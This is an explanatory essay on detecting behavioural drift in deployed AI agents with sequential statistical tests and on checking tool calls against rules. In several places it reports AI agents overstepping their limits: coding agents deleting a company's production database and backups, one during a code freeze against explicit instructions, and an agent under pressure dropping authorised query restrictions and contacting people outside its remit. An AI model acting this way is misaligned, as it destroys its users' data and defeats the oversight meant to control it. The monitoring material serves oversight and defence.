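# Detecting behavioural drift in deployed AI agents with sequential tests, and telling drift from policy violation

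## What counts as drift, and what counts as a violation

Behavioural drift in an AI agent is a lasting change in the probability distribution of what the agent does: which tools it calls, how often, in what order and with what results. A policy violation is an action, or a sequence of actions, that the agent's rules forbid. Either can happen without the other, so operators need different methods for the two. They can detect drift with sequential statistical tests, which reassess the evidence after every new observation, and catch violations by checking actions against the rules.

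### Agents, traces and policies

An agent uses a language model to act over several steps by calling tools such as search, databases or email. According to *How are AI Agents used?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, agents can now browse the web, run code and make payments, often with minimal human oversight. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, distinguish the agent from the model inside it. The model interprets, reasons and selects actions, while the agent is the model together with its memory, tools and the software loop that connects them. An agent can therefore change while its model stays the same, and one that retains memory may differ from week to week with no declared update.

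A trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions, tool calls and outputs in one task or session. If a customer-service agent searches the order database, reads a shipping record, drafts a reply and sends an email, those four steps, in order, form one trace. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, writes a trace as τ = (b₁, b₂, …, b_T), where each b is one action from a finite list. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, records more at each stage: the prompt or context, the response, and any feedback from a user, a tool or the environment.

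An agent that receives the same task twice may take different steps, so one trace is little evidence of whether it has drifted. Over thousands of traces, an operator might find that 40% of tool calls are searches and 10% send email. These proportions estimate a probability distribution over tool calls. The operator can build similar distributions for the order of calls, the values passed to each tool, the length of outputs or the rate at which the agent hands work to another agent. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines twelve such measures into one index. Xie notes that each prompt may depend on everything that came before it, so the steps are not independent. The quantity of interest is therefore often the distribution of the next response given the history so far.

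A policy is the set of rules on what the agent may do. Some rules concern single actions, such as a ban on deleting a production database. Others concern amounts or sequences, such as a cap on emails per hour or a requirement for approval before payment. Fernandez represents enforcement as a function that returns 1 if a trace contains a violation and 0 otherwise.

### An agent that sends more email

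Suppose an agent may send email to customers, and its policy sets no limit on the number of messages. For months, 10% of its tool calls send email. The share then rises to 20% and stays there, but every message goes to an authorised recipient and contains only authorised content. This is permitted drift, meaning that the agent's behaviour has changed but every action still complies with the policy.

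The operator might welcome the rise in email from 10% to 20% of calls if customers have begun to ask for written confirmation, or object to it if the agent has begun to send needless reminders. The same rise would have been a violation if the policy had capped email at 150 messages per 1,000 calls.

Not all writers on agents use "drift" in this neutral way. Rath defines agent drift as a progressive degradation of behaviour, which makes it harmful by definition. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term for an agent overstepping its authority through a series of reasonable-looking steps, so drift always ends in a violation. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) is closer to the statistical sense. It defines a behavioural shift as a change in a chosen measure that exceeds a threshold, where both the measure and the threshold depend on the application.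 The practical advantage of the neutral definition is that we can test whether drift gives warning of violations, instead of settling the question in advance by including harm or violation in the definition.

### The four combinations

In an ordinary week, the email agent neither drifts nor violates its policy. If each of the week's 1,000 calls independently has a 10% chance of being an email, the weekly count averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so a week with 91 emails followed by a week with 109 is unremarkable.

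OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case of drift without a violation. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, though each goblin metaphor was harmless on its own. OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. When the habit appeared in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the company added an instruction to suppress it. After that, the same kind of metaphor in Codex violated an instruction.

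Fernandez produced a larger shift in simulation. The simulated agent had six tools, and the share of calls to the one named "moderate_send" rose from 6% in the first 50 steps to 38% in the last 50 of a 300-step run. The share of calls to the two safest reading tools fell from 72% to 26%. Enforcement recorded no violations because the list of available tools contained no forbidden action. The simulation therefore illustrates permitted drift but does not show how common it is.

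An agent can violate a policy with a single call. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that in April 2026 the coding agent Cursor deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with one call to the company's cloud provider. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes a rule from the agent's instructions against destructive or irreversible commands in git, a version-control system for code, unless the user explicitly requests them. The deletion did not go through git, so it is debatable whether it broke that rule as worded, but the company's founder said that both Cursor's rules and the project's own had failed. In an earlier and clearer case, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database during a code freeze, despite explicit instructions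 not to proceed without human approval.

A single violation barely changes the distribution of an agent's actions. If an agent makes 10,000 calls and one is a forbidden deletion, the share of deletions rises from zero to 0.01%, while the email example moves a share by ten percentage points. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical, is about 0.00005 bits for the deletion and 0.014 bits for the email change. One deletion also doesn't show that the agent's behaviour has changed. If every call had always carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a deletion, any batch of 10,000 independent calls would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. A rule check can stop the first deletion, but a drift test sensitive enough to react to it would also react to a lot of noise.

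Drift and violation can also occur together. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports trials of an agent that queried a contact list and sent emails while messages in the conversation put it under sustained pressure. In all fifteen runs, the agent made at least one query that dropped an authorised restriction, which let in up to 213 ineligible contacts. In two runs, it then contacted people outside its remit. Checking only completed actions would have given a failure rate of 13%, compared with 100% from checking the queries. Because the runs were separate trials, they do not establish a lasting change in a live agent, but the same pattern would count as drift wherever such pressure became routine.

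### What shifts behaviour within the rules

An agent's behaviour may change when a provider replaces the model behind it. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) compared successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on code that contained tests. Versions 4, 4.1 and 4.5 all dropped the test functions, while version 4.6 kept all 28. Providers sometimes update a model without announcing it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on a fixed, dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which the effect was strong in May 2026 and absent from all eight repeat runs in June. The paper infers a silent update from this one documented case. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that the deploying company's change control doesn't cover a provider's releases, so the company may go on comparing its agent with the record of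 a model that has been replaced.

Editing a prompt can change an agent's behaviour on requests the edit was not meant to affect. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) examined revisions to "skills", files of instructions that coding agents read. When a revision added a rule, the six models tested used the rule's key term 38 to 45 percentage points more often on requests where the rule applied, and 2 to 6 points more often on requests where it did not. An editor who checks only the intended effect will miss the smaller increase.

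An agent can change as it accumulates memories, even if nobody edits it. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models stored memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or concern about cost. The memories changed the values the models passed to tools in tasks where those traits were irrelevant. Rates of degraded values ranged from 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. The researchers refined their 105 scenarios to provoke the effect, so these rates describe a stress test, not everyday use.

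*Experience Rot* (2026) studies what happens when a tool changes and an agent's experience comes from the earlier version. In the study, the new version accepts outdated requests and returns the same success message as it does for correct ones. An agent can therefore make the same calls as before and get different results. It may also change its calls after checking the stored data or reading the new documentation.

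A change in the mix of tasks can shift an agent's overall behaviour even if it does each kind of task exactly as before. Suppose email makes up 5% of the email agent's calls in research and 25% in customer service. If research accounts for three-quarters of all calls and customer service for the rest, the overall email share is 10%. If the proportions reverse, the share rises to 20%. Identifying which of these causes triggered an alarm is a separate problem from raising the alarm.

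Operators want some of these changes. A programmer would prefer the Claude version that keeps the tests, and anyone who adds a rule to a skill file wants the agent's behaviour to change. Opinions about a change can also reverse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that on March 4, 2026 the company lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its coding agent, because long delays made the interface seem frozen. Users said they preferred the more capable default, and Anthropic restored it on April 7.

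### Baselines, false alarms and delay

To detect drift, an operator compares an agent's current behaviour with a baseline, which is a record of its earlier behaviour. Rath uses the first 20 interactions of each workflow as the baseline, while Fernandez uses the first 50 steps and never updates them. A baseline from a quiet month can make a normal busy month look like drift.

A false alarm is an alarm raised when the distribution has not changed. Detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. Reducing one usually increases the other. Suppose the operator of the email agent raises an alarm in any week when at least 120 of 1,000 calls send email. If the true share is still 10%, this rule will give a false alarm about once a year. Raising the threshold to 130 reduces that to about once in fifteen years. But if the true share rises to 12%, a threshold of 120 will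 detect the change in about two weeks on average, while a threshold of 130 will take five or six. Sequential tests improve on this rule by carrying evidence over from one observation to the next.

The kind of change also affects the delay. In Fernandez's simulation, the mix of tools shifted gradually from step 50, and the deviation score crossed its threshold 206 steps later, at step 256. Anthropic had a less clear signal with Claude Code. On March 26 the company shipped a change with a bug that made Claude Code repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, and it fixed the bug on April 10. Complaints about quality had begun in early March, before the bug, and Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Its internal evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

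### How far operators monitor agents in 2026

The data needed for drift tests often exists already. Commercial monitoring platforms record traces, costs, response times and grades for output quality, according to *Adoption Telemetry* (2026). *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) notes that staff generally inspect such data afterwards, and that the tools do not intervene while the agent is running.

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that no mature infrastructure exists for monitoring AI agents at the volume and complexity of current deployments. A bank that logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call would face impractical storage and processing costs, and the data would still be split among companies that do not share it. The industry also lacks a common format for traces. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend heavier monitoring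 where the stakes are higher. This is sensible for catching serious violations, but it leaves low-stakes agents with sparse records for building a baseline.

The US standards agency NIST reached a similar view after three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), separates functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system still works as intended, from compliance monitoring, which checks whether it adheres to laws, regulations and other directives. This resembles the distinction between drift and violation, although an agent's policy may contain many rules that no regulator wrote. The report lists detecting drift and setting baselines and thresholds among the unsolved problems in functionality monitoring. Workshop participants were still asking how to tell when a model has become stale.

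## How sequential tests detect a change

An ordinary significance test assumes that an analyst fixes the sample size in advance and checks the result once. An operator monitoring a live agent has no fixed sample size and wants to check the result after every call. Sequential tests use an alarm threshold that accounts for these repeated checks.

### Why repeating a 5% test fails

When nothing has changed, a 5% test gives a false alarm in one sample out of 20. If an operator tests a fresh sample every day, the chance of at least one false alarm within 20 days is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Many dashboards instead retest overlapping data, such as everything so far or the most recent window. Successive results are then similar, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, but it still grows. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), under most typical conditions, someone who keeps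 adding data and rerunning a test such as a t-test will eventually get a significant result even if there is no effect.

Repeated testing seriously inflates the false-positive rate even at practical sample sizes. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on A/B testing, simulated repeated z-tests on data whose true mean was zero. By 10,000 observations, the false-positive rate was more than double its nominal level, even when the stopping rule also depended on the test's power. Testing less often doesn't solve the problem. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which respondents chose at random, and applied an ordinary 5% test after every 10 respondents. The false-positive rate still rose far above 5%.

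Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, compared three methods on data from a judge, a language model that scores another system's outputs. The judge repeatedly rescored a fixed set of items that people had already scored, and each method monitored the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. Li ran 60 simulated streams per condition on each of two datasets, one of assistant replies and one of summaries. Each stream had 1,200 positions, with an item rescored at every fifth position, which gave each method about 240 observations. In streams where the judge changed, the change came at position 300.

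The first method was a rolling z-test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation, which Li describes as standard industry practice. The second was Page–Hinkley, a form of the CUSUM test explained below. Its threshold was set using 60 separate unchanged streams, with a target of false alarms in 10% of them. The third was an e-process, which measures evidence as a gambler's winnings and also had a 10% limit on false alarms. The table shows the results for unchanged streams and for a subtle change, in which a newer model replaced the judge and moved average scores by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1.

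| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | Subtle change detected | Median delay, in stream positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% (replies), 67% (summaries) | 73%, 83% | 130, 168 |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 555, 550 |
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 498, 555 |

The z-test's apparent speed and sensitivity are misleading because it raises so many false alarms. It raised an alarm on all 60 streams of replies that contained the subtle change, but in 16 of them it did so before the change had happened. It also raised an alarm on three-quarters of the streams with no change, so an operator would learn very little from an alarm.

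On the replies, Page–Hinkley detected the subtle change in 8% of streams, the same as its false-alarm rate. It detected larger changes more often. When Li gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, Page–Hinkley detected the change in 65% of reply streams and all summary streams. It also detected every artificial drop of 0.25, but its median delay on the replies was 295 positions, compared with 120 for the e-process.

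I trust the z-test result more than the Page–Hinkley result. With 60 streams, the gap between 75% and 3% is far too large to be explained by chance, and theory predicts it. Page–Hinkley's performance depends on settings an operator chooses, and Li, who proposed the e-process monitor, tried only one method of choosing them.

### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, dates from a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. It adds up the evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

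The likelihood ratio measures the evidence for a change. It is the probability of an observation after the change divided by its probability before. In the email example, email rises from 10% to 20% of the agent's calls, so an email has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.10 = 2. Any other call has a ratio of 0.80/0.90, or 0.889. For a series of independent calls, we can multiply the ratios or, equivalently, add their logarithms. Each email then adds ln 2 = 0.693, and each other call subtracts 0.118.

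If the operator knew that the change could only have happened after call 500, it would be enough to add up the scores from call 501 onwards. But the time of the change is unknown. CUSUM therefore considers every possible starting point and uses the one that gives the largest total. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, shows that this maximum follows a simple rule:

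W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + z(t)), with W(0) = 0

Here z(t) is the log-likelihood ratio of the latest call and W(t) is the evidence so far. The reset at zero makes the rule equivalent to searching over all starting points. Once the total from an old starting point turns negative, a fresh start gives a larger total, so the old calls no longer matter.

Suppose W is zero and the agent sends an email, makes two other calls and sends another email. W goes to 0.693, then 0.575, 0.458 and 1.151. Ten more calls without an email would subtract a total of 1.178 and bring W back to zero.

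Before the change, a call adds 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.118 = −0.037 on average, so W keeps falling back to zero. After the change, the average is 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = 0.044, so W tends to climb. The 0.044 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, which is the average evidence for the change that each call then provides. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* with normally distributed data whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. The shift is invisible in a plot of the raw data, but the CUSUM statistic stays near zero before the shift and climbs afterwards.

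Page–Hinkley, the test in Li's comparison, is mathematically the same procedure. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) explain in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* that quality-control engineers and machine-learning researchers write it differently and cite different papers. In the quality-control form, each observation X adds X − μ₀ − K to a running total, where μ₀ is the baseline mean and K is an allowance, usually half the smallest shift worth detecting quickly. The total again resets to zero if it falls below zero.

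We can put the email example in this form by dividing the scores by 0.811, the difference between the score for an email and the score for any other call. Each email then adds 0.855 and each other call subtracts 0.145. The 0.145 is the baseline of 0.10 plus an allowance of 0.045, so the total tends to rise only if emails exceed 14.5% of calls. After a smaller increase, the average score is still negative, and the total reaches the threshold only if a chance run of emails pushes it there. An allowance that was too large for the subtle change may explain Page–Hinkley's 8% detection rate.

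### Average run length and delay

The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. With a CUSUM threshold of ln γ, the average run length is at least γ. An operator who wants an average of at least 1,000 calls before a false alarm can set the threshold at ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

*Beyond boundaries* gives Lorden's argument for CUSUM's limit on false alarms. The argument begins with a test that starts at one fixed call, adds up log-likelihood ratios without resetting, and stops if the total reaches ln 1,000. If nothing has changed, the probability that this test ever stops is at most 1 in 1,000. Lorden proved that if a new copy of the test starts at every call, and any copy stopping raises an alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 calls. CUSUM is equivalent to running all these copies, because W tracks the largest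 of their totals.

In 1971 Lorden also found a limit on how fast any test can be. He measured delay in the worst case, which means the least favourable time for the change and the least favourable data before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that arrives when W is at zero. If I is the average evidence per observation after the change, then for large γ, any test with an average run length of at least γ has a worst-case average delay of at least about

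ln γ / I

CUSUM achieves this limit as γ grows. In the email example, the formula gives 6.9/0.0444, or roughly 156 calls.

Actual performance is better than these figures, which are a guarantee and an approximation. A closer calculation for the email example gives an average run length of about 35,000 calls and an average delay of about 140. The run length far exceeds the guaranteed 1,000 because the guarantee has to hold for every pair of distributions. An operator who can simulate unchanged behaviour could lower the threshold and detect changes sooner.

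The delay depends on the logarithm of the run length, so reducing false alarms adds little delay. If the operator's agent makes 1,000 calls a week, guaranteeing one false alarm a year instead of one a week requires a run length 52 times as long. This raises the threshold by ln 52, or about 4, which adds about 90 calls to the delay.

CUSUM also detects a change much faster than a weekly check. The earlier weekly rule raises an alarm when at least 120 of 1,000 calls send email, which gives a false alarm about once a year. If the share jumps to 20% at a random point in the week, the rule takes about 700 calls on average to detect the jump, because it can raise an alarm only at the end of that week or, sometimes, the next. A CUSUM with the same actual false-alarm rate takes about 150 calls. The weekly rule resembles a Shewhart chart, an older quality-control method that judges each batch separately.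 Xie and colleagues say such charts are weak because they ignore past observations.

The size of the change affects delay more than the false-alarm rate does. If email rises from 10% to 12%, the average evidence per call is 0.0021, even for a CUSUM designed for exactly that change. That is about one-twentieth of the evidence from a rise to 20%, so the delay will be many times longer whatever test the operator uses.

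### E-processes as bets

This form of CUSUM requires a formula for the probability of each observation before and after the change. The formula is easy to write for a choice between two kinds of call, but may be impossible to write for judge scores or text. E-processes replace the likelihood ratio with a bet, which requires much weaker assumptions.

A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that 10% of calls send email. Before each call, the gambler stakes one-ninth of the money on "email" at odds of nine to one, which are fair if the claim is true. If the call sends an email, the gambler wins nine times the stake, which doubles the money. Otherwise the gambler loses the stake and keeps eight-ninths of the money.

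The multipliers, 2 and 0.889, are the same as the likelihood ratios in CUSUM. If 10% of calls send email, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889 = 1, so the gambler cannot expect to make money, whatever stopping rule they use. If the share is 20%, the average multiplier is greater than 1 and the wealth tends to grow exponentially. An e-process is a running measure of such wealth. Formally, it is never negative, and if the claim is true, its expected value at any stopping time is at most 1.

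Ville's inequality, published by Jean Ville in 1939, limits the probability of a false alarm. If the claim is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 20 units. If this happened with a probability above 5%, the expected wealth at the stopping time would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, the starting wealth, which is impossible at fair odds. An operator who raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, no matter how often they check the wealth.

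The same idea works for scores between 0 and 1. Li multiplies the wealth by 1 plus a stake times the difference between the baseline and the latest score. The stake may depend on earlier scores but not on the latest one, and it must be small enough that the wealth can't become negative. The guarantee then requires only that the average score, given the earlier scores, stays at its baseline. The scores don't have to follow a normal distribution or have a constant variance.

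Monitoring several quantities at once requires a higher threshold. For the assistant replies, Li tracked five scoring criteria and bet on both a rise and a fall in each, which made ten e-processes. Each had to reach 100 instead of 10, so that the chance of any false alarm stayed below 10%.

A single e-process can be slow to detect a late change. If the email share stays at 10% for 1,000 calls, the gambler's money typically shrinks to about 10⁻¹⁶ units. If the share then rises to 20%, the gambler needs nearly 900 calls to recover the losses and reach 20 units. The gambler can lose less by betting little until the past data suggest a change, as Li's procedure does, or can start again with new money.

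### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, take the second approach. They start a new gambler with one unit at every observation, so that whenever the change comes, someone has just begun to bet and has no losses to recover. An e-detector combines the wealth of all these gamblers. Adding it up gives a version of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a classical alternative to CUSUM:

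M(t) = (1 + M(t−1)) × e(t), with M(0) = 0

Here M is the total wealth, the 1 is the new gambler's money, and e(t) is the multiplier from the latest bet. If the operator uses the largest individual wealth instead of the total, the result is a version of CUSUM.

In the email example, e(t) is 2 for an email and 8/9 for any other call. Over the same four calls as before (an email, two other calls and another email), M goes from 0 to 2, then to 2.67, 3.26 and 8.52. During a long spell without emails, M settles at 8, because (1 + 8) × 8/9 = 8. From there, seven emails in a row would raise it to 18, 38, 78, 158, 318, 638 and 1,278.

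An alarm threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000, as Shin and colleagues prove. By call t, the gamblers have put in a total of t units. When nothing has changed, all the bets are fair or worse, so the expected total wealth at the alarm is at most the expected number of calls. The wealth at the alarm is at least 1,000, so the expected number of calls must be at least 1,000 too.

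This guarantee is much tighter than the one for CUSUM. In the email example, the actual average run length is about 1,300 calls and the average delay is roughly 80. CUSUM with a threshold of ln 1,000 has an average delay of 140, but it also gives far fewer false alarms, so comparing these delays is unfair to it. With a threshold of 3.7, CUSUM also has an average run length of about 1,300, and its delay drops to about 67.

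Whether CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts is faster depends on how we measure delay. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) notes that CUSUM is exactly optimal for Lorden's worst-case delay, while Shiryaev–Roberts is optimal for a measure of delay when the change comes long after monitoring begins. For an operator, I think the more important difference is in setting the threshold. Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts when there is no good sample or model of unchanged behaviour. The operator then has to use the guaranteed threshold for either procedure, and the Shiryaev–Roberts sum always reaches the same threshold no later than the CUSUM maximum.

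In their main example, they monitored the point differences in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games without assuming a distribution. They assumed only that the difference never exceeded 80 points and that a poor team's average was −1 or below. With a guaranteed run length of 1,000 games, the e-detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned to the team.

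### Two kinds of false-alarm guarantee

A single e-process limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, for example to 5% over the agent's whole lifetime, whereas an e-detector limits the average rate of false alarms, for example to one per 1,000 calls. An e-detector that runs for long enough on an unchanged agent will normally raise a false alarm.

Xie and colleagues explain that the time to a false alarm is approximately exponentially distributed for procedures such as CUSUM with high thresholds. On that approximation, a test with a true average run length of 1,000 calls has a 63% chance of a false alarm within the first 1,000.

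A detector can also have a long average run length and still be likely to raise a false alarm early. For example, a detector that raises an alarm at the first call with probability 90% and otherwise waits for 10,000 calls is useless, yet its average run length is about 1,000. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) calls this weakness front-loaded false alarms, and adds limits on the probability of an alarm by each fixed time. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) imposes a similar limit, because otherwise a procedure could achieve a short delay by raising frequent alarms before any change.

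Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, state that for an e-detector with a threshold of A, the probability of a false alarm in the first m observations is at most m/A. With a threshold of 1,000, that probability is at most 5% for the first 50 observations. For a trial of known length, an operator could also use the CUSUM thresholds in *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025), which limit the probability of a false alarm over a fixed number of observations.

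An operator can keep the fresh starts and still limit the lifetime probability of a false alarm by dividing one unit among all the gamblers, instead of giving each new gambler a full unit. The total wealth is then an e-process, so Ville's inequality applies. But there are infinitely many possible starting times, so later gamblers must receive less and less.

Saha and Ramdas give the gambler who starts at observation s an amount that shrinks slightly faster than 1/s. In the email example, a gambler who starts at call 10,000 receives less than a millionth of a unit. If the share rises to 20% at that point, this gambler alone needs about 390 calls to reach 20 units, whereas a gambler who starts with one unit needs 156 to reach 1,000. The extra delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so the worst-case average delay has no upper limit, as Shin and colleagues point out.

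If the operator doesn't know the original email share, the average delay before an alarm can be infinite. A stream that sends 20% email from the first call onwards counts as unchanged, so a test with a 5% lifetime limit on false alarms must raise no alarm on at least 95% of such streams. A stream that switches from 10% to 20% after 50 calls could, by chance, look exactly like one of them, so there is some probability that the alarm never comes. Even a tiny probability of an infinite delay makes the average infinite. Saha and Ramdas therefore use delay bounds that hold with high probability instead of on average.

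The choice between the guarantees should depend on what happens after an alarm. If someone reads some traces and restarts the test, an occasional false alarm is tolerable and the shorter delay is useful. The lifetime guarantee makes more sense if an alarm automatically suspends an agent that people depend on.

### When the new behaviour is unknown

So far the operator has known that email would rise to exactly 20%. Real operators rarely know the size of a change, or even its direction.

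The false-alarm guarantees still hold if the guess about behaviour after the change is wrong, because they depend only on behaviour before it, but detection can take much longer. If the share rises to 12% while the operator is using the CUSUM designed for 20%, with its threshold at 6.9, the average score per call is still negative, at −0.02, and detection takes about 3,600 calls. A CUSUM designed for 12%, with the same actual false-alarm rate, would take about 1,600. If the agent began to send less email instead, the original test would almost never raise an alarm.

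One remedy is to estimate the new behaviour from the data. Xie and colleagues describe the generalised likelihood ratio, which checks every possible time of change and, for each, uses the new email share that best fits the later calls. This adapts to changes of any size, but it usually has no simple update rule, so the computation grows with the length of the record. Operators can limit the search to a recent window, but the best window length depends on the size of the change, which they don't know.

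Another remedy is to average several e-detectors, which gives another e-detector. An operator could run four versions, designed for shares of 5%, 12%, 15% and 20%, and raise an alarm when their average reaches 1,000. In the worst case only one version grows, and it has to reach 4,000 to bring the average to 1,000. By the same approximation that gave 156 calls, this adds at most ln 4/0.0444, or about 31 calls, to the delay for a rise to 20%. For a rise to 12% it adds at most 660 calls, which is modest relative to the 3,300 that the approximation gives for a version designed for that change. If I had to monitor an agent without a clear idea of what might change, I would start with a mixture like this.

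Mixtures are harder to design when the observations are text or images, because these can change in so many ways. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between a narrow measure, which is sensitive to the expected change but may miss others, and a broad one, which covers more changes but detects each less well. The paper's own monitors learn what to bet on as data arrive.

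The behaviour before the change may also be uncertain, which threatens the false-alarm guarantee. If the true baseline share is 12% and the operator believes it is 10%, the CUSUM designed to detect a share of 20% gives a false alarm about every 3,600 calls instead of every 35,000. An estimate from 250 independent calls has a standard error of about two percentage points, so an error of this size would be common. Zhou and colleagues estimate the baseline from a calibration set and prove that the average run length approaches its target as the set grows. In their experiments, as few as 30 calibration observations were enough for effective control, but this may not hold for rare actions, which might not appear at all in such a small sample.

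Saha and Ramdas avoid estimating the baseline separately. In the email example, their method would calculate an e-detector against every possible constant share and raise an alarm only when the smallest reached the threshold, meaning that no single share fits the whole record well. The method still needs a reasonably long record from before the change, because after only a few calls a constant share of 20% would fit almost as well as a change from 10%.

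### Gradual changes

The delay formula assumes that behaviour changes all at once. Suppose instead that the email share rises steadily from 10% to 20% over 1,000 calls. The average CUSUM score stays negative until the share passes 14.5%, which takes about 450 calls. If we ignore chance fluctuations, the total then takes about another 410 calls to reach 6.9, so the alarm comes roughly 870 calls after the change began, when the share is close to 19%. Fluctuations will usually trigger the alarm earlier, but the delay will still be far longer than after a sudden jump.

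A test designed for a smaller change would start to accumulate evidence earlier. For example, one designed for 12% has a positive average score once the share passes about 11%. It accumulates evidence slowly, but that matters less when the change is gradual. This is another reason to use a mixture.

The speed of detection also depends on how the operator calculates the baseline. Franck and colleagues report that quality-control engineers usually take the baseline mean from a target or earlier data, whereas machine-learning researchers who use Page–Hinkley most often average all observations so far. With a running average, a gradual change raises the baseline it is compared with. If the agent had made only 1,000 calls before the rise began, the running average would reach 12.5% by the end of the rise. The test would then compare a current share of 20% with 12.5% instead of 10%, and evidence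 would accumulate more slowly.

Behaviour may also keep changing after it leaves the baseline, a possibility Xie raises for language models. A sequential test can still raise an alarm, because it only needs enough evidence against the old behaviour. But the formula ln γ / I no longer gives the delay, because the evidence per observation varies with time.

A temporary change can also set off an alarm. Ten emails in a row are enough to take CUSUM from zero past 6.9, even if the agent then returns to normal. Such a run is extremely unlikely if calls are independent and 10% of them send email. But an agent could easily produce one by notifying ten customers about a delayed shipment, and the alarm would reflect that one task instead of drift.

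## The view that rules on actions are enough

An operator who cares only about wrongdoing might skip sequential tests and check every action against the policy instead.

### The case for rules

When a rule check fails, the operator learns which call broke which rule, for example that the email agent tried to write to an unauthorised address. The check needs no record of past behaviour, so it works on the agent's first day and after a change of model. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that rules should also be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce every verdict.

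Timing matters even more, because a rule engine can check a call and block it before it runs. With a delay like CUSUM's 140 calls in the email example, a drift alarm would come far too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

On this view, permitted drift is not a failure, because the agent is still doing what the operator allowed. An operator who objects to the agent sending more email has found a gap in the policy and should write a rule to fill it.

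Writing the rule into the agent's prompt is not enough, because the model may ignore it. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tested agents on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with written policies. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%. That is a large improvement, but a hospital that cannot tolerate a single leak of its patient database needs a check that makes the leak impossible.

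### How a rule engine intercepts a tool call

A language model proposes a tool call by naming a tool and its arguments, and the surrounding software carries out the call. A rule engine applies its rules after the model proposes the call and before the software runs it.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) divides each rule into a trigger, a check and an enforcement step. In the paper's example, a proposed bank transfer triggers the rule. The engine checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, pauses the agent and asks the user to confirm. Other rules can stop the task, run a different action or ask the model to reconsider.

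If the engine blocks a call, it needs to give the agent the reason. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that removes the rejected call from its record of the trace and returns an explanation, such as that the agent must check the refund policy first. The agent can then try again. The design in *Auditable Agents* (2026) also produces a signed, timestamped record of each decision to allow or block a call.

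*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) identifies three places to intercept calls: inside the agent's software, on the protocol that connects it to its tools, and on the network connection to the model provider. An engine inside the agent's software has the most context, while one on the network connection has to reconstruct calls from raw traffic. Some software lets an engine act only after a tool has run. The engine can then withhold the result from the agent, but this does not restore data the tool has deleted. Operators also have to decide whether calls should go ahead if the engine crashes.

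### Contracts over whole traces

Some violations involve several calls. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an external email. Each step may be harmless, but together they may leak confidential data.

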